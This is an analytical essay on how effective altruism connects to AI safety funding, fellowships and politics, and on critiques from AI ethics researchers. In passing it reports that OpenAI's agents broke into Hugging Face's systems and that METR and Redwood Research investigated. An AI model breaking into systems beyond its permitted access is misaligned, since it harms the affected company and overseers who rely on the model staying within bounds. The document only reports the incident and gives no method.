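People can accept money from effective altruists without being effective altruists themselves. For example, Coefficient Giving recently approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Those who join will be paid with effective altruist money whether or not they agree with effective altruism.

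### Membership

Nobody seems to have published a survey that asks a representative sample of AI safety workers whether they call themselves effective altruists or rationalists, perhaps because there is no list of safety workers to sample from. The closest substitutes are a survey of effective altruists about their priorities and a survey of safety leaders at an invitation-only meeting.

*EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025) is based on about 1,850 responses from effective altruists, who rated each cause on a five-point scale from "not any resources" to "top priority". Thirty-five per cent rated AI risks a top priority, and 30 per cent gave global health and poverty that rating. About 70 per cent put each of the two at or near the top of the scale. In 2015 global health had been clearly ahead. Ballan notes in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members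 prioritize?* that AI and animal welfare are the only causes whose ratings have risen steadily since the survey first included them.

Respondents to the survey also said how the movement should divide its resources. On average, they gave 37 per cent to people alive now, 35 per cent to longtermist causes (a category that included global catastrophic risks) and 24 per cent to animals. Those who considered themselves highly engaged gave 39 per cent to longtermist causes, against 30 per cent among the less engaged. The highly engaged are therefore keener on AI, but even they don't want most of the resources to go to it.

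These numbers don't measure what fraction of AI safety workers are effective altruists. A survey might find that a third of Catholics admire nursing above all other jobs, but we still wouldn't know what fraction of nurses are Catholic.

The other survey, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, comes closer to the people in question. It reports answers that 59 attendees of a "Summit on Existential Security" in February 2026 gave before the event and agreed to publish. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent. They could also pick up to three kinds of work that most deserved significantly more resources. Only 15 per cent picked technical safety research, while advocacy, policy and corporate campaigning came near the top.

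The report calls the respondents "leaders and key thinkers", but a commenter on effective altruism's own forum, whose wife attended the summit, said that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs it and chooses whom to invite. Another commenter complained that the organisers had selected for agreement with one cluster of views, and guessed that this cluster accounts for about 30 per cent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. A third named clusters outside it, including academic machine learning, Pause AI campaigners, Anthropic and MIRI. That commenter therefore placed MIRI outside the effective altruist cluster, whereas journalists and the movement's largest funder have placed it inside.

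### Fellowships and student groups

Staff can bring a community's ideas to organizations that don't take its money. The best-known example is the Horizon Institute for Public Service, whose fellowships Politico made controversial in 2023. Horizon trains people with technical knowledge, places them in government offices or think tanks that want such staff, and pays them. The host decides what they work on. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* explains that a 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people who work in Congress or the administration. The office gets an expert for free, and many fellows later get a permanent job there or elsewhere in government.

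By the newspaper's count, Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republican congressional offices and six with Democratic ones, as well as others in the White House and the Departments of Defense and Commerce. Think tanks including RAND and the conservative Heritage Foundation also took fellows. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million in 2023. Two of Horizon's senior staff had worked at a Georgetown University think tank founded by Jason Matheny, who now runs RAND and once sat on Horizon's advisory board.

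It is harder to establish whether all this has changed any law. Horizon's own profiles describe one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee who worked on "supporting export controls" and another who researched such controls at the Commerce Department. Many effective altruists favour limits on selling advanced chips to China, but so do national security hawks with no connection to them. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a fellow and in August 2025 introduced a bill to give American customers priority in buying the best chips. His office didn't respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

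Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the newspaper that it is a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has a stake. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and doesn't screen applicants for ideology. Some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic view of AI and against burdensome regulation. But Stretton's objection applies even if every fellow is neutral, because an office that accepts free staff gets them in the fields that a donor chose to fund.

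University groups and training programmes come earlier in the path into the field. The Harvard Salient, a conservative student magazine, describes Harvard's effective altruism group as the product of outside money. It says that the Centre for Effective Altruism has paid recent graduates to organise on campuses, and that two founders of the Network for EA Support and Training advise the Harvard students. Sarah Bluhm, one of the network's co-presidents, replied that it only gives advice and resources and that students choose their own officers and programming. The other, Matt Reardon, said its organisers also arrange speakers and meet interested students one to one. It is not unusual for religious and political groups to pay organisers in this way. The magazine's more serious allegation is that the groups reserve jobs and introductions for believers. The psychologist Steven Pinker, a faculty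 adviser to the Harvard group, said he knew of no ideological test for its fellowships but that he takes no part in its decisions.

The main route into technical AI safety research is a training programme called MATS. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025) says the programme takes around 100 scholars a year, admits 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni now work full time in AI safety and security. A few selective programmes can shape the outlook of a field of 1,100 people fairly quickly.

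### Family and friends

The closest personal tie is through Karnofsky. He sits on the board of Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor, which pays for much of the outside scrutiny of AI companies. He also works at Anthropic, one of the largest of those companies, and is married to Daniela Amodei, so he has a family stake in it.

Neither side has hidden the relationship, and Coefficient has taken a step to separate its financial interests from its policy work. Manifund reports that in October 2026 Coefficient said it and Good Ventures would, by default, donate their shares in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in to the Against Malaria Foundation. As Manifund describes it, the rule covers the two organisations' investments but not their directors' private interests.

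Some of these ties involve groups that examine AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research published the first independent investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026. The Stanford Review reports that Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigation's three authors, used to work at Coefficient and is married to Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation in which METR began. Another author, Ryan Greenblatt, is chief scientist at Redwood, which Coefficient funds. The investigators were independent of OpenAI, which is the most important kind of independence for this inquiry, but not of the wider community that had been warning about such incidents. A reader who distrusts that community might want a second inquiry by people outside it.

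### Is AI safety an "epistemic community"?

Social scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised experts who share beliefs and methods and claim authority on a policy question. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one such community, which sustains itself by recruiting members and producing knowledge in ways that reinforce each other.

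They examined four places where this happens: online forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. A student might read the forums, take careers advice from 80,000 Hours, enter a competition, and then get a research job where a donor from the same circle pays their salary and colleagues from the forums read their work.

In the survey by Pedersen and Moss, effective altruists who rated AI risks highly were less likely than others to think the movement should defer to mainstream experts, which fits this description. But Ahmed and her co-authors studied the places where the community gathers, so their method was bound to find one. An engineer who works on the reliability of AI systems in a university department and never visits the forums wouldn't appear in their evidence. They show that the community exists and how it reproduces itself, but they don't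 measure how much of the field lies outside it. Their account also predates the rapid growth in funding since 2024.

A closed community would matter most if its members accepted one another's results without checking them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) looked for outside checks in ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With a sample this small, the true share of alignment papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. Navaie classified the papers alone and had no matching sample from the rest of computer science, so the result can't show that alignment researchers check each other less than other computer scientists do. Nine of the ten papers discussed their own limitations substantively.

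### How to read a network map

Several writers have tried to map all these ties. DataRepublican, a conservative writer on Substack, announced a map of the effective altruist network in 2026. She had seen people on X trace the money behind calls for a slowdown after Jacob Coxon's resignation, and the effective altruist label kept coming up. She defines effective altruists as people who count distant and future lives equally, don't always put humans first, and regard any chance of extinction as enough to justify action.

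Her definition has some support, since respondents to the 2024 survey somewhat agreed that they were comfortable with low-probability, high-impact projects. But on average they were neutral about whether the very long-term future matters most. A map of grants and jobs can't show which respondents a particular person resembles.

The Stanford Review made a more specific case in October 2026, arguing that effective altruists planned the campaign for an AI slowdown. Part of its argument starts with Pacing the Frontier, a July 2026 open letter in which 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow automated AI development. Two nonprofits, Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards, gave the letter "organizational support". Encode receives money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. The Review says that Tallinn, whom it describes as a notable effective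 altruist, founded and now leads both funders.

The first link in the chain is well supported, because the letter itself acknowledges the help. But "organizational support" could mean anything from drafting the text to running the website. The Review cites Encode's own disclosures for the link between Encode and its donors, but gives no amounts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended 88 grants in 2025, averaging about $390,000, so a grant from it is a tie shared by many organisations.

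The claim about Tallinn is only partly right. He has supplied most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money, but Manifund names Ethan Ashkie as chief executive of the corporation that runs it, lists a two-person board without Tallinn, and says twelve part-time recommenders took part in the 2026 round. Tallinn was one of several founders of the Future of Life Institute, whose president has long been the physicist Max Tegmark. Calling Tallinn an effective altruist is defensible, but his published priorities are a better reason to expect his grantees to favour a slowdown than any views he may hold on charity. He wants to fund speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI.

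The Review's argument about Guidelight is weaker. It connects one of Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley, to the fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried because Hedley was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025 and Longview had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's fund. That fund collapsed in 2022, before Hedley became a director. The other leader, Steven Adler, once worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, whose founder, Jason Crawford, the Review calls a "fellow effective altruist" without giving a reason. Crawford is known for advocating "progress studies", which looks for ways to speed up scientific and economic growth. Some effective altruists like that project, but it would be an unlikely place to prepare people for a campaign to slow technology down.

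Even if every link in a chain is reported correctly, a longer chain is weaker evidence of influence. If, for illustration, each of four links independently has a 70 per cent chance of carrying influence, the chance that influence passes from one end to the other is 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent. Chains are also very easy to find in this field. When one donor supplies more than half of the listed money, almost any two safety groups connect through it in two steps, even if their staff have never spoken. A map like the Review's would therefore look much the same if there had been no plan.

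The Review offers a little evidence that people acted together, which is needed to show that there was a plan. The Wall Street Journal published its interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his resignation thread, from an account less than a week old with no followers. Three people, including Encode's general counsel, reposted the thread within 15 minutes. Coxon had clearly arranged the interview in advance, and he may well have told a few allies when to expect the post. People who resign in protest often do both. That takes far less coordination than staging the whole sequence, which began when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. The Review also traces the careers, donors and former romantic partners of people at the nonprofits, but it offers no such ties for the 1,300 employees who signed the letter.

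## Why do researchers in AI ethics object to the connection?

Some of effective altruism's fiercest critics, most of whom work in AI ethics, want governments to regulate AI companies more strictly. They think the harm AI already does should come first, and they object when a community they distrust decides which dangers governments take seriously. Opponents of AI laws have since borrowed some of their arguments.

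### The distraction argument

In 2023 the editors of the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on public debate about extreme risks, quotes their conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The argument behind the editorial goes roughly like this:

1. The public has limited attention, funders have limited money and lawmakers have limited time.
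2. Warnings about extinction take up some of each.
3. Without the warnings, those resources would go to harms that AI causes now, such as biased software, misinformation and loss of privacy.
4. Present harms have real victims, while extinction is speculative.

Therefore, people who warn about extinction make things worse for those whom AI is already hurting.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reply to a version of the objection built on four effects that critics attribute to talk of extinction: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians writing laws about future systems. They found little evidence that talk of extinction had caused any of these. For example, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other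 current problems in 2024 but vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which dealt with catastrophic risk. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so he has a stake in the answer. The California example is also weaker than it looks, because the legislature spent months on SB 1047 before the veto and nobody knows what else it would have done with that time.

Critics often add that AI companies encourage talk of extinction because it makes them look responsible and postpones regulation. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy executives usually played down the dangers of their products, and that a company that frightens lawmakers invites regulation. Some AI executives do warn of extinction, but others argue that such warnings distract from current problems. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, said that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic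 predictions.

The claim about public attention is the easiest to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. A control group saw no headlines. Everyone else read five headlines with short introductions that described AI as a threat to human survival, a source of present harm, or a benefit, depending on the group. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how much they would matter.

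People who read about extinction became more convinced that AI could cause it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently become less worried about present harms. In the first experiment, they rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those harms than the control group did. In the second, they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correction for testing multiple hypotheses. Only this result suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from present harms, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. People in every group of that experiment thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

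In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when people hear about nearby harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They add that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained public action. If so, advocates have trouble holding the public's attention with these warnings.

This is good evidence that fear of extinction doesn't reduce other fears, at least in the minutes after somebody reads a few headlines. But participants could rate every danger as highly as they liked, so a high score for extinction didn't leave fewer points for bias. Research budgets and legislators' time are limited, and Hoes and Gilardi did not study them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise says that their result leaves open questions about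 funding, expertise and regulatory attention. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" taking place at the expense of present problems. The LessWrong post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* overstates the result when it uses the study to declare that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

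Safety research doesn't seem to have displaced ethics research overall. *Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026), a paper on race and AI safety written with Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. Ethics papers stayed between 5 and 7 per cent, and their number grew from 318 to 1,213. At the general AI and language conferences, however, the share of ethics papers had fallen to 4.2 per cent by 2025. Ethics research might also have grown faster if safety had not attracted so many young researchers.

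Whether AI safety takes money from ethics research depends on what funders would otherwise have supported. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who provide most of the philanthropic money for AI safety, would probably have spent it on malaria or farmed animals, so ethics researchers may have lost little funding from them. But a government ministry with a fixed AI budget may well have to choose between testing AI systems for bias and testing whether they help people make bioweapons.

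*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse. For example, a country flooded with misinformation might respond badly to a pandemic. Anyone who accepts this argument has a reason to work on present harms, even if they care only about extinction.

### TESCREAL and eugenics

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to where the ideas came from. In a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, they grouped seven ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres explains the unfamiliar terms in *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Truthdig's transcript of a discussion between the two. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings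 radically. Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement and emerged mainly in the early 1990s. Singularitarians emphasise the moment when machines begin to improve themselves, which I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion. Cosmists want to colonise space and eventually re-engineer the universe.

Torres, a former longtermist, says they needed an acronym because the same people were involved in several of these movements. Nick Bostrom, for example, took part in the extropian movement in the 1990s, helped found longtermism, and has close ties to rationalists and effective altruists.

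Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, says that Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting about money, and histories of eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Their argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that could do almost any intellectual task. It runs roughly as follows:

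1. Eugenicists developed transhumanism in the twentieth century.
2. The other ideologies in the bundle grew out of transhumanism or share ideas and members with it.
3. These ideologies drive the race to build AGI, as well as the fear of it.
4. The discriminatory attitudes of the early eugenicists are still common among the followers.

Some AI ethics researchers argue that the attempt to build AGI carries eugenic ideals forward, and that we should not trust the people involved to say what is good for humanity.

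The history of transhumanism supports the first claim. The biologist Julian Huxley named the movement in a 1957 essay, and according to the University of Fribourg he was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

But the university also notes that Huxley was the first head of UNESCO and a founding member of the World Wildlife Fund. In 2021 UNESCO adopted a recommendation on AI ethics that emphasises fairness, and nobody rejects it because of Huxley's views on breeding. An idea can come from a bad source and still be true. The fear of AI also has other origins, since Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener warned that machines might escape human control before any of these movements had organised around AI.

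An idea's history can still suggest which assumptions to check. Gebru and Torres trace the TESCREAL bundle's preoccupation with IQ to early eugenicists, and the theory of an intelligence explosion does tend to treat intelligence as one quantity that a machine can keep increasing. A critic could reasonably ask whether that assumption is correct, but the answer would have to come from research on minds and machines, not from the history of eugenics.

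The claim about present attitudes matters most for judging people who work on AI safety today, but there is less evidence for it. Gebru and Torres quote offensive statements by prominent figures and point to support for Charles Murray, a writer known for his claims about race and IQ. Torres also mentions Peter Singer's 1980s book *Should the Baby Live?*, which defended infanticide for some disabled newborns. These examples show that some influential people have held such views, but not how common the views are among effective altruists or people who work on AI safety. Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism* objects that the label attributes any member's worst views to everyone in the bundle. Gebru and Torres acknowledge that not everyone who works on AGI shares these ideologies.

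Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. It is of very little use in debates about AI law, because Gebru and Torres list both Jaan Tallinn and Marc Andreessen among the bundle's wealthy supporters, but Tallinn wants speed limits for AI and Andreessen wants it free of regulation. Torres acknowledges the split but says the two camps share a vision of the future and disagree about how likely AGI is to kill everyone. That disagreement largely determines how someone responds to a safety bill.

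Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on where the ideas behind AGI came from. Engineers test a product against its intended use. A system intended for every use has no specific use to test against, so Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can design adequate tests for it and that it is therefore unsafe. A defender of AGI might reply that developers can test a general system for particular dangers, such as helping to make weapons. That would still leave many uses untested, and the objection seems serious whatever one thinks of transhumanism.

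### Who decides what counts as safety

In the Truthdig discussion, Gebru also made a more practical objection. She said that people who worried about superintelligence used to be on the fringe of her field, where she could avoid them, but are now at the forefront of its funding and are "preventing me from doing my job".

Silva extends this complaint about power into an argument about whose interests count. Whoever defines "safety" decides which harms companies test for and which failures require action. The people who define it come from the small, closely connected community that Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors described, and their definition centers on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control and leaves out racism. Rules based on it will therefore protect some people much better than others. Silva draws on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats the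 prosperous white man as representative of all humanity.

The field's demographics and funding give the argument some support. Most effective altruists who answered the 2024 survey were white, and most were men, although the survey did not cover AI safety workers specifically. The field's independent groups also depend heavily on one donor, Coefficient Giving. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* similarly criticizes rich countries for focusing on existential risk, which it describes as "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

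Silva found that, of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race in their titles or abstracts and none named Black communities. Only 11 per cent mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of the 4,226 ethics papers. Silva used the narrow definition of safety found in AI companies' own policies, which puts most work on social bias under ethics, and acknowledges that this definition partly produces the result. In a separate check of vocabulary, which avoids this problem, only three of 254 papers about race described racial harm in the language of safety.

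The figures may reflect how rarely safety papers discuss people at all, rather than a particular neglect of Black people. Most of the papers are about how models work internally, attacks on them, or training methods. Even catastrophe is a rare subject, with only 28 papers dealing mainly with control, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Ethics researchers don't do especially well on Silva's measure either, as 77 of their papers, or 1.8 per cent, named Black communities.

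Silva's best evidence comes from several papers that found that filters for toxic language, and the training meant to make models behave well, harm some minority users, especially speakers of African American English. Researchers who never check for such effects could make a system "safer" on their own tests but worse for millions of people. Most of the frameworks that leading developers publish also have no threshold at which discrimination would require them to act. Silva names two exceptions, from Nvidia and Cohere.

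Advocates can reply that extinction would kill everyone, so protection against it serves every group. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he said that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter". This is true, but the same reasoning would justify putting off every other problem for as long as any risk of extinction remained. It also doesn't answer the complaint about tests and filters that harm people now. Still, a narrow group can be right about the dangers it lists even if it leaves others out. Silva's evidence is a good reason to add discrimination to safety rules but no reason to remove bioweapons from them.

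### How far apart the two fields are

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often researchers in the two fields work together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 6,442 that dealt with safety or ethics. They used keywords to sort these into 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 with terms from both fields. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

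They report that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field, but part of that separation comes from their method. They labelled authors by the keywords in their papers, so a "pure" safety author and a "pure" ethics author could never be co-authors in this data, because a joint paper would have given at least one of them a mixed label. And 51 per cent of the authors had a mixed label, which is hard to reconcile with two closed communities.

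Roytburg and Miller also emphasise how few people connect the fields. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lay on 88 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 86 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random, so most of this concentration is probably unrelated to the divide. The share of safety and ethics author pairs that a chain of five co-authorships could connect is more informative. It was 16.9 per cent, against 21.5 per cent with shuffled labels, so the gap between the fields is real but looks moderate.

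Researchers from both sides have sometimes taken joint positions. Roytburg and Miller cite broad support for the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, though Gebru and her co-authors on an earlier paper about language models publicly criticised it. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI holds a conference for both fields. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, and the sociologist Alondra Nelson contributed to the International AI Safety Report of January 2025. Roytburg and Miller complain that such reports largely neglect bias and fairness, which seems too harsh here, since the report has a section on bias.

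Gebru and Torres agree with MIRI that companies should stop trying to build AGI, though their reasons have almost nothing in common. Gebru and Torres urge developers to build systems with defined purposes instead, while MIRI wants governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

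## How did the connection become a political accusation?

Before November 2022, hardly anyone outside effective altruism cared who paid for work on AI risk, although the grants were public. That month, the movement's most famous donor went bankrupt and, within three weeks, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which made AI an urgent subject for legislators. By the spring of 2024, reporters, politicians and rival companies were citing ties to effective altruism as a reason to distrust AI policies and the people who worked on them.

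### Sam Bankman-Fried and the Future Fund

In 2012, William MacAskill suggested to Bankman-Fried, then a student, that he could do more good by earning a fortune and giving it away than by working for a charity. Bankman-Fried later founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and was a billionaire before he turned 30. In February 2022 his foundation opened the Future Fund, which paid for work on humanity's long-term prospects, including the risks from AI and engineered pandemics. Nick Beckstead, who had worked under Karnofsky as a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, ran the fund, and MacAskill advised it. By the end of June the fund had committed about $132 million.

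Bankman-Fried spent money on companies and politics too. FTX acquired a $500 million stake in Anthropic, as VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* (2023) reported. A political committee he funded spent more than $10 million to support Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist who ran for Congress in Oregon on preventing pandemics and lost the Democratic primary.

In November 2022, FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and found that billions of dollars were missing, because Bankman-Fried had let his own trading firm use them. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

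The collapse damaged the reputation of the causes Bankman-Fried had funded, partly because some of the money had probably belonged to his customers. Effective Ventures, then the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to repay about $27 million. Critics also saw the fraud as a product of the movement's way of thinking. In an interview that March, the economist Tyler Cowen had offered Bankman-Fried a hypothetical bet with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the world's value and a 49 per cent chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried was willing, with some caveats, to take it repeatedly. Each round raises the expected value by 2 per cent, since 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, but the chance that anything still exists after ten rounds is 0.51¹⁰, or about 1 in 840.

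Someone who reasons like this might well gamble with other people's deposits. But this is a strange argument against AI safety advocates, whose main complaint is that AI companies are making this kind of bet with everyone's lives.

Later evidence was mixed on how much the movement's leaders should have known. TIME reported in March 2023 that former colleagues of Bankman-Fried had warned several leaders, including MacAskill, about his conduct years earlier. A law firm that investigated for Effective Ventures found no evidence that anyone at the organization knew about the fraud. These accounts are compatible and suggest that the leaders were poor judges of a rich supporter. The financial tie to Anthropic ended in 2024, when FTX's administrators sold the stake for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors.

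### The two open letters of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The early signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who had shared computer science's highest award for his work on deep learning, as well as Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

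Critics soon looked at who was behind the letter. In the European Union's register of lobbyists, the institute had named the Musk Foundation as its main funder, along with Founders Pledge, a charity with roots in effective altruism. Musk had fallen out with OpenAI and registered his own AI company that same month, so some people suspected that he wanted time to catch up. No major laboratory paused, and Musk did nothing to dispel this suspicion when he went on to build some of the largest models in the world. But his motives are little evidence of why Bengio or Russell signed. The letter also warned of propaganda and lost jobs, which are not especially longtermist worries.

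On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement asking the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed again, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers. According to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023), policymakers were in "a state of panic" when Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a global AI summit a few days later.

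Open Philanthropy had given the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million in late 2022. The grant helped fund the organisation that collected the signatures, but it can't explain why Hinton, who didn't need the money, believed the statement he signed.

The executives' signatures raised a different suspicion, that leading companies were talking up the danger to get rules that would keep out competitors. Sam Altman had told Congress two weeks earlier that regulation was "essential". The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, which is critical of the large AI companies, points out that within fifteen months he was lobbying against a minor safety provision. This counts against the idea that OpenAI wanted strict rules for its own benefit, but it is also a reason to doubt Altman's sincerity in signing.

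### Yudkowsky's article in TIME

Yudkowsky refused to sign the March letter because he thought it asked for too little. On 29 March TIME published his alternative, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He wrote that building a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present circumstances would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He therefore wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with a limit on the computing power anyone could use and a record of every specialised chip sold.

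He also wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a forbidden data centre, its members should be willing to destroy the centre by airstrike and should fear a war less than a breach of the ban. He added that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange.

The passage follows from his premises. If a single system anywhere could kill everyone, a treaty that one country can ignore protects nobody, and even a terrible war would be better than extinction because some people would survive it. Governments have occasionally acted on a milder version of this reasoning, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. But the conclusion depends on being nearly certain of the danger. Someone who thinks a forbidden data centre has a 1 per cent chance of ending the world might reasonably support safety laws but refuse to risk a nuclear war over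 it.

The day after the article appeared, a Fox News reporter asked about it at a White House briefing, and the press secretary laughed. In June the investor Marc Andreessen wrote in an essay that believers in AI risk were calling for extreme restrictions, up to airstrikes on data centres and nuclear war. By then the passage had become a frightening summary of what "doomers" wanted. Yudkowsky has said he meant force used by states to uphold a treaty, never violence by individuals.

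It is a fair summary of Yudkowsky's position, including the part about nuclear war, which his opponents did not make up, but it is badly wrong about the field as a whole. The March letter asked for a six-month pause, and the May statement named no policy. Several of the policy experts Open Philanthropy funded in Washington favoured licensing AI companies, which assumes the companies will keep operating.

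### Politico's reports on Washington and London

Bordelon (2023) reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows through the Horizon Institute. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer relied on three colleagues for AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed with Senator Josh Hawley requiring companies to get a licence to work on advanced AI.

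These placements are well documented, and Horizon listed its fellows on its website. Critics alleged that the placements served the interests of OpenAI and Anthropic, to which Open Philanthropy and Dustin Moskovitz had financial ties. The audit researcher Deborah Raji told Bordelon that only a few companies could cope with a licensing regime, which would entrench their monopolies. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules for frontier models would burden the richest companies and spare start-ups, whose systems are less dangerous. Both could be right, because a rule that covers only the largest models does not affect a small company until it tries to build one, when it may struggle to afford the licence.

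Another problem with the theory that Anthropic's friends were seeking licences on its behalf is that Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, had publicly opposed them that June because they looked like "picking winners". POLITICO's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* offers an explanation other than greed. Robin Hanson, the economist who had shared a blog with Yudkowsky, said many effective altruists think that "fewer players who are more carefully watched is safer". If so, they might accept a concentrated industry for the sake of safety, though that would still worry anyone who fears monopoly.

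The funders also denied choosing fellows for their beliefs. But Bordelon found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. The same document said it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

None of this shows that a fellow changed a law. Bordelon wrote that fellows appeared to be taking direct roles in writing bills, but he didn't trace any clause to them. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan. Senator Martin Heinrich's office said senior aides supervised its fellow, and a Commerce Committee aide said the committee's fellow had worked mostly on a law about computer chips. Congress never enacted the Blumenthal–Hawley plan.

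There was better evidence of an attempt to persuade Congress from outside. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several policy experts. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained the request by saying that the document was not yet final. Open Philanthropy had given RAND $5.5 million for research on AI risk that same month, which staff who read the proposal might have wanted to know.

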